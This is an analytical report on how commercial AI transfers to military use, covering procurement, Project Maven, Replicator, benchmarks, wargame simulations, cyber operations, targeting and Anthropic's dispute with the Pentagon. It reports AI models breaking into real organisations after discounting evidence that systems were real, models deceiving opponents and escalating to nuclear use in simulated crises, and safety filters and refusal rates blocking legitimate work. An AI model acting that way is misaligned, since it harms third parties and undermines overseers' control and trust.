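Officials at every agency GAO examined said they had to work out on their own how to buy AI. GAO looked closely at only 13 purchases, four of them by the Pentagon, and says that they can't represent the whole government. The Pentagon didn't require its staff to record what they had learned, so the next office could easily repeat Maven's early mistakes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) had already recommended department-wide guidance on buying AI.

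### Why AI companies hesitate to sell to the Pentagon

The best-known objection to military work is ethical, because of the protests that led Google to leave Project Maven in 2018. But surveys suggest that most people in the industry don't object to military work in principle. In *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology surveyed 160 AI professionals at American companies. About 38 percent felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, 24 percent felt negative and the rest were neutral. Few of the people invited replied, so the exact percentages aren't reliable.

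For the dissertation *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Andrew Bowne, an Air Force lawyer, surveyed people who make business decisions at AI companies, then interviewed some of them about the reasons for their views. The companies varied in size and in their experience of the defence market. Participants generally found the Pentagon an attractive customer but disliked its contracts. They wanted to discuss the problem with the customer, negotiate terms, change the product as they learned more and get a prompt decision. Traditional defence contracts instead set fixed requirements at the start and impose rules that don't exist in the commercial market.

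Bowne concludes that contract law and purchasing practice are among the biggest obstacles, and recommends wider use of other transaction agreements. Firms with strong objections to military work may have been less willing to answer questions from Bowne, an Air Force lawyer, so the research could understate ethical concerns. Bowne finished the research in early 2023, when very few companies sold anything like today's general models. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with four leading AI companies fit the conclusion well, although the size of the agreements may have mattered as much as their terms. Better contracts don't remove every objection, and a dispute over Anthropic's conditions of use has kept its model, Claude, off GenAI.mil.

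### What changes when the product is a weapon

Suppose an army wants to adapt a commercial vision model so that a drone can recognise armoured vehicles. The army needs images from the drone's own camera, taken from different heights and in different weather, and people who know enough about vehicles to label them. In 2017 Maven's team labelled more than 150,000 images by hand for its first training sets. Analysts in the Middle East began using the software that December, about eight months after the project started.

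This was fast, and it is good evidence that commercial AI transfers readily to military use. However, the software only marked objects in video for analysts who were already watching it, so they could catch its mistakes. When a drone attacks by itself, nobody is checking for mistakes such as marking a school bus as a target.

Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that the quality of a company's services affects results more than the quality of its algorithms. The same is probably true of weapons. When the enemy changes its camouflage or starts using decoys, an army needs engineers to collect new images, retrain the model and send out an update, so the original model may be a small part of what the army pays for.

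The drone also has to send what it sees to command software, probably made by another company, in a format that software can read. Each system's owner has to cooperate. If the army didn't buy the right to see how an older system works, it may have to pay the manufacturer to connect the new one or do without the connection.

A drone whose link is jammed can't send images to a data centre, so the model has to run on a chip inside the drone. The chip's weight and power use reduce the drone's range or the amount of explosive it can carry. Engineers can make the model smaller, but a smaller model may miss more targets, so they have to test it again. The programme office decides how much accuracy to give up for more range.

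Testing a weapon can take longer than all the steps before it. An office worker can judge a summary by reading it, but testers have to fly a drone many times against jammers and decoys to learn how often it attacks the wrong target. Officials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined, universal tests for AI exist yet because the systems vary so much. Government guidance recommends testing with data that the supplier can't see and that closely resemble what the system will process in use. An army preparing for a war with China has no recordings of such a war to test with, whereas a bank can use last month's transactions.

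A weapon also needs approval from more senior people. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review many such weapons twice, before development and again before fielding. These reviews are meant to identify weapons that work as designed but that commanders couldn't control well enough or use lawfully.

The Pentagon's oversight of its AI projects is patchy. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit, examined how the department applies its "Responsible AI" principles, which are meant to make AI safe and trustworthy enough for people to adopt it quickly. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports on a survey in which ten parts of the department each answered questions about one AI project. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the principles. Four had not identified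 any operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's output once it was in use.

The Pentagon has reported 378 uses of AI, so ten can't represent them all. GAO ran the survey in the summer of 2025, before Hegseth's January 2026 strategy, so the strategy can't have caused these gaps. But in it, Hegseth told officials to go faster while the gaps remained. The office in charge of responsible use had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

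### What happened to Replicator

The Pentagon has already tried to hurry a large number of autonomous systems through all these steps. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced that Replicator would field thousands of them within two years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), Hicks wanted to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops in the region with many cheap drones that commanders could accept losing. China would also spend more than the United States if it had to fire an expensive missile at each drone.

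Replicator's second aim was to create a purchasing process that the Pentagon hoped to repeat for other technologies, and Harvard's Belfer Center points out that the name refers partly to this process. The Pentagon sought about $1 billion over two years and chose flying drones, boats and an underwater vehicle from several companies. It also hired seven companies to write software that would let the machines work together.

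Bill Greenwalt, a specialist in defence purchasing, told Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon's system was "simply not capable of acting on the proposed timelines" unless officials worked outside the normal rules. Officials worked around many of the rules, but by the August 2025 deadline the programme had delivered only hundreds of systems (the exact number is classified). DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative — but questions linger* (2025) quotes T.S. Allen, who had directed the first phase until earlier that summer, as saying that "thousands more" were on contract and still coming off the assembly line.

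Besides late production, Replicator had technical faults and trouble integrating its systems, according to reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* cited by Responsible Statecraft. People familiar with the programme told the newspaper that three of the roughly dozen systems were unfinished or existed only as a concept when the Pentagon selected them. At a demonstration in August 2025, an uncrewed boat lost its steering and drifted away, and software on several other boats failed to identify objects correctly. In an earlier exercise in the Pacific, drones from different manufacturers sometimes had trouble coordinating when they were out of the operator's sight.

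The choice of the Switchblade 600, a drone that flies into its target, shows how a deadline can lead an army to pass up newer equipment. An earlier version had performed poorly in Ukraine, and an analysis from an Army intelligence centre suggested that it would be vulnerable to jamming. The manufacturer says it has since made extensive improvements, but the Army declined to buy the newer models for Replicator because switching would have caused delays.

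People involved in the programme disagree about what went wrong. Some blame the military services for pushing to buy systems that weren't ready, while others consider the setbacks a normal part of moving fast. Hicks said Replicator was on track when she left office in January 2025. Supporters quoted by The Washington Times (2025) say it succeeded in its more important aim of changing how the Pentagon buys new technology, and people involved say it shortened the usual process by years.

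The supporters are probably right about speed. Delivering hundreds of new systems in two years is quick for the Pentagon, which often takes longer than that to get money for a new programme. But most of the reported failures came after the contracts, in the steps Replicator did less to shorten. We can also learn little from Replicator about frontier models, since most of its products came from companies that already sold to armed forces. If those companies found integration difficult, a maker of chatbots would probably find it harder.

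### Why money and access aren't enough

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli (2019) ask in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* why China has struggled to match the best American weapons despite its money, factories and spies. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship to rival HMS *Dreadnought* within a few years. A century later, China spent far longer trying to build a fighter comparable to the American F-22 and still had trouble with the engines.

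Their explanation is complexity. By their count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. With more components, there are more ways for them to interfere with one another. Engineers learn to solve these problems through years of trial and error, and much of what they learn never appears in a blueprint, so stealing the blueprint doesn't provide all the knowledge needed to build the aircraft.

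This theory is about one country imitating another, but it also applies to a civilian company entering the weapons business. An AI company knows how to train models, but not how a particular aircraft's heat, vibration and radio signals will affect a camera, or what the pilot will do when the software is wrong. A rival country that steals the model or downloads an open-weight one also lacks that knowledge, unless its own arms makers have it.

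The theory works best for the most complex weapons that armed forces buy, such as stealth fighters and submarines, and much less well for cheap drones. Ukraine and Russia have repeatedly copied each other's drone designs within months, because a small drone has few parts and both armies can try out changes in combat.

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, treat AI as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. A decision also needs data to predict from and judgement, by which they mean deciding what matters and how much. If prediction becomes easier, good data and sound judgement become more valuable because they are needed more often.

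They expect automation to work well when the data are good and people agree on the goal. Much office work meets both conditions. When the goal is clear but the data are poor, they warn of "premature automation", in which a machine acts confidently on bad information. When the data are good but the goal is in dispute, people should decide with a machine's help. When neither condition holds, people should decide for themselves.

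The warning about premature automation applies to a drone hunting tanks in a crowded town. Its goal may be clear, but the enemy is deliberately corrupting its data with smoke, decoys and false signals. Deciding whether to attack a bridge that civilians also need requires judgement, because a commander with a more accurate estimate of the damage would still have to decide how many deaths to accept.

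Today's models can do much more than the image classifiers that were common when Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing. A chatbot can list the arguments for and against an attack and recommend one option. This makes prediction and judgement harder to separate in practice, since a tired officer may simply accept the recommendation. But someone still has to decide which goals the model should pursue and take responsibility for them, because otherwise the army adopts whatever priorities the developers gave the model.

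In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that who adopts a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Britain built the first true aircraft carriers, for example, but its navy saw them mainly as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies reorganised more fully around carriers as a main striking force and gained more from them.

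In a 2018 article on AI and the balance of power, Horowitz notes that commercial investment could make AI cheaper for armed forces and help it spread. That lowers the financial barrier but not the organizational one. An army might need to promote software specialists, let junior officers act on a machine's warning, or close a headquarters section whose work a model now does. Officers whose careers depend on the old arrangement may resist, sometimes for good reasons.

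The Pentagon has found it hard even to count its AI specialists. In 2024 it told GAO that it planned to label its AI jobs by September 2026, but that it needed more money to do everything GAO had recommended. Its AI office has also been reorganised repeatedly. The most recent change, in August 2025, put the office under the department's head of research. The office's chief had previously reported to the deputy secretary.

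### Which steps are getting shorter

There are good reasons to expect transfer to speed up. A general model needs far less adaptation than Maven's first software did. Workers on GenAI.mil, for example, built their AI agents without labeling any images. Coding agents can now write much of the software that connects two systems, provided they can see how both work. They can also search for security flaws, which might shorten accreditation.

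Procurement rules have changed as well. In March and April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to buy commercial products wherever possible and told officials to cut provisions from the Federal Acquisition Regulation that the law doesn't require, with some exceptions, such as those that protect security. In March 2025 the Pentagon also made its faster route for buying software the default. In November Hegseth put senior officials in charge of groups of related weapons and gave them more freedom to trade cost and performance against speed. The January 2026 strategy created the board that can waive other requirements.

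It is too early to say how well this is working, and GAO says the same of all the ways agencies now buy AI. ChatGPT's accreditation came almost entirely after the January strategy, which suggests that an order to hurry doesn't by itself create secure servers or free up the people who test them.

The reforms help most with contracts and could also help a good deal with accreditation. General models and coding agents help most with adaptation and with connecting systems. None of them can supply recordings from a war that hasn't happened. A better model can learn from fewer examples, and engineers can create artificial ones, but someone still has to check the artificial examples against real conditions. Changes to contracts also don't prevent an enemy from jamming radio links.

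Testing could also get faster. AI can write test cases and run thousands of simulated flights overnight, so testers can save field trials for the situations that look most dangerous. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office from 94 to 46, arguing that it duplicated work done elsewhere. Having fewer testers may reduce delays, but even when a waiver removes the obligation to run a trial, the unit that receives the weapon still needs to know how often the weapon fails.

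Training and reorganisation depend least on the quality of the model. People may need no training to use a new version of a chatbot, but a brigade that relies on AI to find targets has to learn what to do when the software fails and who may overrule it. Units learn this in exercises, and they can hold only a limited number each year. Hegseth's Swarm Forge project could help by bringing elite units and technology companies together early, as long as the units playing the enemy are free to jam and deceive the drones.

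## How well does commercial AI perform in military conditions?

How well commercial AI performs in military conditions depends mostly on the task. Researchers have tested it on some military tasks much more than others, and very few of the published results come from combat.

### Image recognition and domain shift

Much of the difficulty in recognising military targets comes from domain shift, the difference between the data a system learned from and the conditions it is used in. An image-recognition program learns which patterns of pixels tend to go with which label. If all its training pictures show missiles from the side, it may learn to look for a long outline with wheels underneath, but the wheels aren't visible from directly overhead. The program has no other information about what a missile is, yet it still produces an answer and a confidence score.

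In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental targeting program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its confidence was 90 percent.

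Later accounts sometimes describe this result imprecisely. Air Force Times (2026) gives 25 percent as the program's accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing an experiment. The 90 percent figure was the program's own estimate of its accuracy, not an Air Force measurement. Simpson did not say how many images the experiment used, so the 25 percent is better read as an illustration than as a measurement.

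The false confidence worried Simpson more than the low accuracy. If the scores were reliable, an analyst who received 100 detections at 90 percent confidence could expect about ten mistakes. At 25 percent accuracy, about 75 would be wrong, and the analyst could not tell from the scores. A model produces its confidence scores from the same learned patterns as its answers, so both can be wrong for the same reason.

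A self-driving car company can fill gaps in its training data by filming more streets, but an air force can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle and in all weather.

Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a report that Maven's first program identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy a week after combat trials began in the Middle East. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that Maven was about 60 percent accurate, compared with 84 percent for human analysts at XVIII Airborne Corps. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to around 30 percent.

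These numbers come from tests on different images and objects, so they don't show that Maven got worse between 2017 and 2024. The drop in performance in snow is more informative, since snow hides outlines and changes the contrast between a vehicle and the ground. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a comparable test of the current system. Newer vision models learn from far more varied images, which should make them more reliable in bad weather, but an enemy can keep using nets, paint and decoys to create new differences from the training images.

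Even high accuracy can mislead when targets are rare. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass through an area and ten of them are missile launchers. A program that detects 90 percent of launchers and mistakes 5 percent of the other vehicles for launchers will classify about 95 percent of the vehicles correctly. But it will raise about 59 alarms, only nine of them for launchers. The program still saves a lot of work if an analyst checks each alarm, but a drone that attacks on each alarm will usually hit the wrong vehicle.

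Maven would not necessarily be good enough if it matched the analysts' 84 percent. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* rejects average human performance as a safety standard because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. An analyst who can't see through snow usually knows it and can ask for another image. Comparing error rates can help decide who should look at the images first, but not whether a machine should act on them by itself.

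### Language models in simulated crises

Language models are harder to test than image-recognition programs because a crisis has no correct answer to check the model's response against. Researchers have instead had models play national leaders in simulated crises.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models in simulations of eight imaginary countries over 14 days. In each simulation, copies of the same model ran all eight countries. Each model was run ten times in each of three starting scenarios. The countries chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for steps towards peace to 60 for nuclear attack. All five models showed some escalation, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the two weeks. Even in the scenario that started without a conflict,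 GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26.

The models differed greatly in how violent they became. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 did so in about 0.2 percent of its actions. GPT-4-Base, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm, did so in about 7 percent. Its stated reason for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." No people played the game, so the study can't show whether human leaders would have been more careful. Rivera and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and warn that the results depend on how they worded the instructions.

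Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral scenario with a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, to test how much the prompt's wording matters. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

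The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. It used only one model and one scenario, and it didn't measure whether the countries achieved any of their aims, so a country that always gave in would have scored very well. But it does show that some of the alarming behaviour is easy to change. In *DoD's AI Balancing Act*, Panter argues more broadly that critics test models under conditions unlike responsible use, while companies exaggerate how soon their models can replace intelligence analysts.

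*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts. The experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president during a hypothetical confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan, and the models simulated teams facing the same crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. That number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled the experts less.

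The simulated teams also argued too little. Lamparth and colleagues describe the teams' discussions as having a "farcical harmony". Telling a model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. When the researchers added the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. The top priority was to protect American lives, which may explain the change.

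Newer models have partly overcome this weakness. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. They kept track of whether their opponents meant what they said, predicted their next moves and sometimes deceived them. Without the results from games with deadlines, these models would have looked like a clear improvement on the earlier ones, which couldn't tell a pacifist from a sociopath.

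They were not more restrained, though. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was cautious and lost every game against other models. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75 percent of its games against other models. Its opponents had come to predict restraint, and just before GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear attack, Gemini predicted that it would hold back.

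The design of the games accounts for some of this. The countries were fictional, the rules rewarded winning, and in some scenarios the leader was told that an opportunity would never return. Deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those a rule that simulated accidents had replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one. The games had no human players for comparison.

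Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, used a different design and found much milder behaviour. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2, the same briefings and options that American university students received in four training exercises on subjects such as Taiwan and the Arctic. The models mostly justified their choices by appealing to cooperation and stability. The models agreed with the students on 25 to 54 percent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second.

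Each decision had three to six options, so a player choosing at random would have matched the students between a sixth and a third of the time. By the second round, the models' agreement with the students was close to chance. This low agreement doesn't show that the models chose badly, because the students weren't experts and a second group of students might have disagreed with the first just as often.

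GPT-5.2 produced answers about stability in one study and used nuclear weapons in the other. A staff officer who asks such a model for advice may therefore get a different answer depending on how the question describes the deadline or stakes. This is a serious weakness if the officer relies on the model's advice, but it matters less if the officer only wants a list of options.

### Planning, doctrine and the law of war

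Most military planning is more routine than a nuclear crisis, and models do better at it when the problem is well defined. In the first of the Air Force experiments described earlier, the planners already knew which targets to hit and which aircraft and weapons they could use, according to ThreatBeat. Some of the AI plans in that experiment wouldn't have worked, but nearly all of the best tool's options in the later one were valid, so the early failures seem to have been fixable, at least for this kind of task.

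Before that point, staff have the harder job of working out what the problem is, which American forces call mission analysis. They read orders, intelligence reports and legal advice, some of it contradictory, and identify what the commander must achieve, what the limits are and what is still unknown.

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in October 2026 on writing briefs about fictional crises. Planning experts wrote ten crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 specific points for judging the briefs. Some points were things a good brief should include, and others were mistakes it should avoid. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the points right.

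The models included 58 percent of the points stated outright in a single document, 49 percent of those that required combining several facts, and 33 percent of those that required inference. They were good at listing the limits on an operation but poor at working out what the commander would need to know next. In one crisis, Claude Opus 5 listed a hostile government's weaknesses and separately recommended publishing evidence of its killings, but never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the government's hold on power.

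Most failures were omissions, which are hard to notice in a well-written brief. The models also made three to five of the listed mistakes per brief, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest mistakes and scored clearly higher overall than the older GPT-5.4, so models are improving. But giving models more time to reason made no consistent difference.

Safety filters caused another problem. Claude Fable 5.1's filter cut off every brief the model wrote for one crisis and four out of five for another, mid-sentence and without explanation. A filter that protects the public from dangerous advice can make a commercial model unreliable for military users, even when the model is able to do the work.

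The 62 percent score is hard to judge because no human staff took the test. A planning team needs a week or more to write such a brief and would presumably miss some points too. The experts who helped check the grading often disagreed. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells AI to the Pentagon. Another AI model graded the briefs, although models from two other companies ranked them similarly. The test is therefore much stronger evidence for using a model to write a first draft than for replacing the staff.

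Training on military material can improve small models' specialised knowledge. *SALUTE* (2026) found that a model trained for defence did better than two versions of Qwen3-8B, a small general model, on all eight kinds of question it tested about doctrine and military news. On a question about why a unit might put off surveying reference points on the ground while GPS was working, two general models chose a plausible but wrong answer. The comparison doesn't show that the defence model would beat a frontier model, which might have learned the same doctrine from public manuals.

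Knowing doctrine is different from applying the law of war in combat. *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. For some of the models, the table shows how often their recommendations complied with the law of war and how well they made tactical decisions in open country and in cities, scored from 0 to 1.

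| Model | Complied with the law of war | Decisions in open country | Decisions in cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-4B (small) | 38.5% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-3B (small) | 31% | 0.33 | 0.11 |

All nine models did worse in cities, where civilians and protected buildings complicate decisions. The larger models' legal mistakes were often about proportionality, meaning whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The small models sometimes recommended attacking hospitals without mentioning that the law protects them.

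The small models matter because they can run without a connection to a data centre. On a gaming laptop they took 27 to 31 seconds to reach a decision, far longer than the five seconds Li and colleagues allowed for urgent ones. Compressing the models made them somewhat faster but much less careful, and Llama's compliance fell from 31 percent to 7.5 percent. In early 2026, then, the models that did well were all too big to run on a laptop. Small models improve quickly, so the gap between them and the large ones may already be narrower.

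Li and colleagues used three AI models as judges, and all three were also among the nine they tested. Military law experts wrote the checklists, which limits the bias this could introduce, but the exact percentages still call for some caution. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and Zhang (2026) also found important gaps when they asked 21 commercial models 519 questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics.

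Refusing more often didn't make a model more lawful. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of the WARBENCH scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 percent, yet Claude complied with the law more often. The commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict but answered equally violent ones from the former Soviet Union, and an army would find such gaps hard to predict.

### Cyber operations

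The strongest case for easy transfer is in cyber operations. A company testing its own defences and a military unit breaking into an enemy's network both need to find weaknesses in software and work out how to use them. Armies and governments also run many of the same commercial products as everyone else, so there is often little domain shift. And unlike fighting a war, hacking is something a model can practise millions of times, because a computer can check whether each attempt worked.

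States are already using commercial models for cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, without needing to build a military model first. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, but only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

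AI models became much more capable in 2026. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' systems during tests that should have stayed in a controlled environment. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which testers had told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real. They had the skill to break in, but a military would also need them to stay within its approved targets.

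In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks by people using AI. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

Some military operations are much harder than this. A commander may want to disable one air-defence system at a particular hour, and that system may run rare software on an isolated network. The attackers who used Stuxnet against Iran's nuclear programme, in an operation that became public in 2010, reportedly tested it first on real centrifuges like Iran's. A commercial model can't supply that equipment or the intelligence needed to choose it. Side effects are also hard to predict. Russia's NotPetya attack on Ukraine in 2017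 spread around the world and caused billions of dollars of damage, some of it in Russia.

### Speed and accuracy in combat

The 2026 war with Iran is the largest known use of AI-assisted targeting. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. Craig Jones, who studies military targeting, told Fortune (2026) that striking at that speed and volume would have been almost impossible without AI. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the rate of precision strikes unprecedented for the United States and says AI seems to have made it possible.

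AI very probably helped, but nobody has published a measurement of how much. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, weapons, enemy air defences and how many targets planners had identified before the war. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American-led coalition used almost 20,000 guided weapons in about a month, without today's AI. One target can take several weapons, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show that a high rate of strikes doesn't by itself prove what AI contributed.

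The number of targets also does not show how many were the right ones. On 28 February a strike hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them students. According to the Arms Control Association, *The New York Times* reported that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. The *Los Angeles Times*, as described by The Decoder (2026), linked the strike to ageing target databases and a missed note identifying the building as a school.

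If that account is right, the main error was outdated information rather than a program that mistook a school for a barracks. A faster targeting system doesn't correct a wrong entry in a database, and it leaves people less time to notice one. But software could help prevent such mistakes. The Decoder mentions the idea of automatically checking targets against public maps and sending suspicious ones to a person.

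Small error rates matter more as the pace of targeting increases. If 99 percent of 13,000 targets were correct, 130 would be wrong. Noema's *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* describes an Air Force aim of hitting 1,000 targets an hour. Spending five minutes checking each target would take more than 80 people working without a break. A force could hire them, but it would be easier to shorten the checks.

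A former head of the Israeli military said that its analysts had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system could produce 100 a day. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that another system, Lavender, had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said that a sample check had found Lavender wrong about 10 percent of the time, and that they sometimes spent only 20 seconds on a person before approving an attack.

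At that error rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped analysts, who examined each target themselves. Outsiders can't check either account. Israel built these systems for its own intelligence work, so they are better evidence of how AI can affect the pace of a war than of how well commercial models transfer to military use.

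Ukraine provides better evidence on accuracy, at least for one narrow task. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that target-tracking software, which steers a drone after jamming cuts its radio link, had raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten. The estimate doesn't come from a controlled trial, and results vary with the weather, the jamming and the pilot.

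The task is also made easier because the pilot has usually chosen the target already. The software only has to follow an object it saw a moment ago from nearly the same angle, so there is little domain shift. A drone that searches for its own target has to tell a tank from a tractor, and a working tank from a wreck or a decoy. According to Air Force Times, every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it always leaves the final decision to strike to a person. There don't seem to be reliable figures on how often drones that can attack without a person's decision choose the right target.

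American forces have learned from the war too. Ukraine was the first chance to try Maven in a conventional war between two armies, and Lieutenant General Christopher Donahue, then commander of XVIII Airborne Corps, called it "our laboratory", as Nordot reports. Maven took in data from satellites and Russian soldiers' Instagram accounts. Sorting that much material is useful even if the software makes mistakes, provided analysts have time to check what it finds.

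### Comparison by task

Commercial AI transfers best when the military task resembles a civilian one and someone can catch mistakes before they do harm. Air Force general Luke Cropsey similarly argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* for uses narrow enough that operators still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. The table applies both tests to the main military uses.

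| Task | Likeness to civilian work | Can people catch mistakes in time? | How well commercial AI transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | Very close | Usually, by reading the draft | Readily, as the wide use of GenAI.mil suggests, though nobody has measured the benefit well |
| Software and cyber | Very close, except for rare or isolated systems | Usually for code, which people can test first; less often for attacks, which can spread | Readily for writing code and finding common weaknesses; less so for precise attacks on military systems |
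| Intelligence analysis | Close for translating and summarising; less close for judging doubtful sources | Often, if analysts can see the original material | Well for sorting large amounts of material; poorly for deciding what to believe |
| Planning | Close for assigning known resources; less close for defining the problem | Often, but omissions are easy to miss | Well for drafts and options; the best model still missed many points in MA-Bench |
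| Targeting | Limited, because enemies hide and deceive | Only if the pace leaves time to check | Clearly faster; no public evidence that it is more accurate overall |
| Autonomous weapons | Limited, although many parts are commercial | Rarely, once the weapon is on its own | Well for following a target that a person has chosen; unproven for choosing one |

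## Can a military rely on companies it does not control?

A model may do military work well, but an army can't rely on it if the company that makes it won't sell it or will sell it only for some purposes. Traditional arms makers rarely refuse an order because governments are their main customers. Most leading AI companies earn far more from businesses and the public, so they can afford to turn down a defence ministry.

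### Google's exit from Maven and the looser rules that followed

Google joined Project Maven in 2017, but most of its employees did not find out until early the next year. More than 3,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. In June 2018 managers told staff that Google would not renew the contract when it ended the following March. The company also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

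The contract was reportedly worth at least $9 million, a tiny sum for Google, and other companies took over the work. Maven carried on.

Companies later relaxed their rules. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, though it still forbade using its models to develop weapons. That December it announced a partnership with Anduril, a weapons company, to improve defences against drones. Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Two of its executives explained the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win.

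Anthropic sold to the military early but kept some limits on how it could use Claude. The best public record of the company's dispute with the Pentagon is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Claude Gov's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it one of four contracts with leading AI companies.

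### What Anthropic refused and what the Pentagon demanded

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to ChinaTechNews' *US AI arms race* (2026), which relays reporting by *The New York Times*, Anthropic dropped all of its restrictions, which had run to 25 pages, except the two on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

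Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. That objection could disappear as models improve. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. For example, an agency can already buy location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed account of someone's life.

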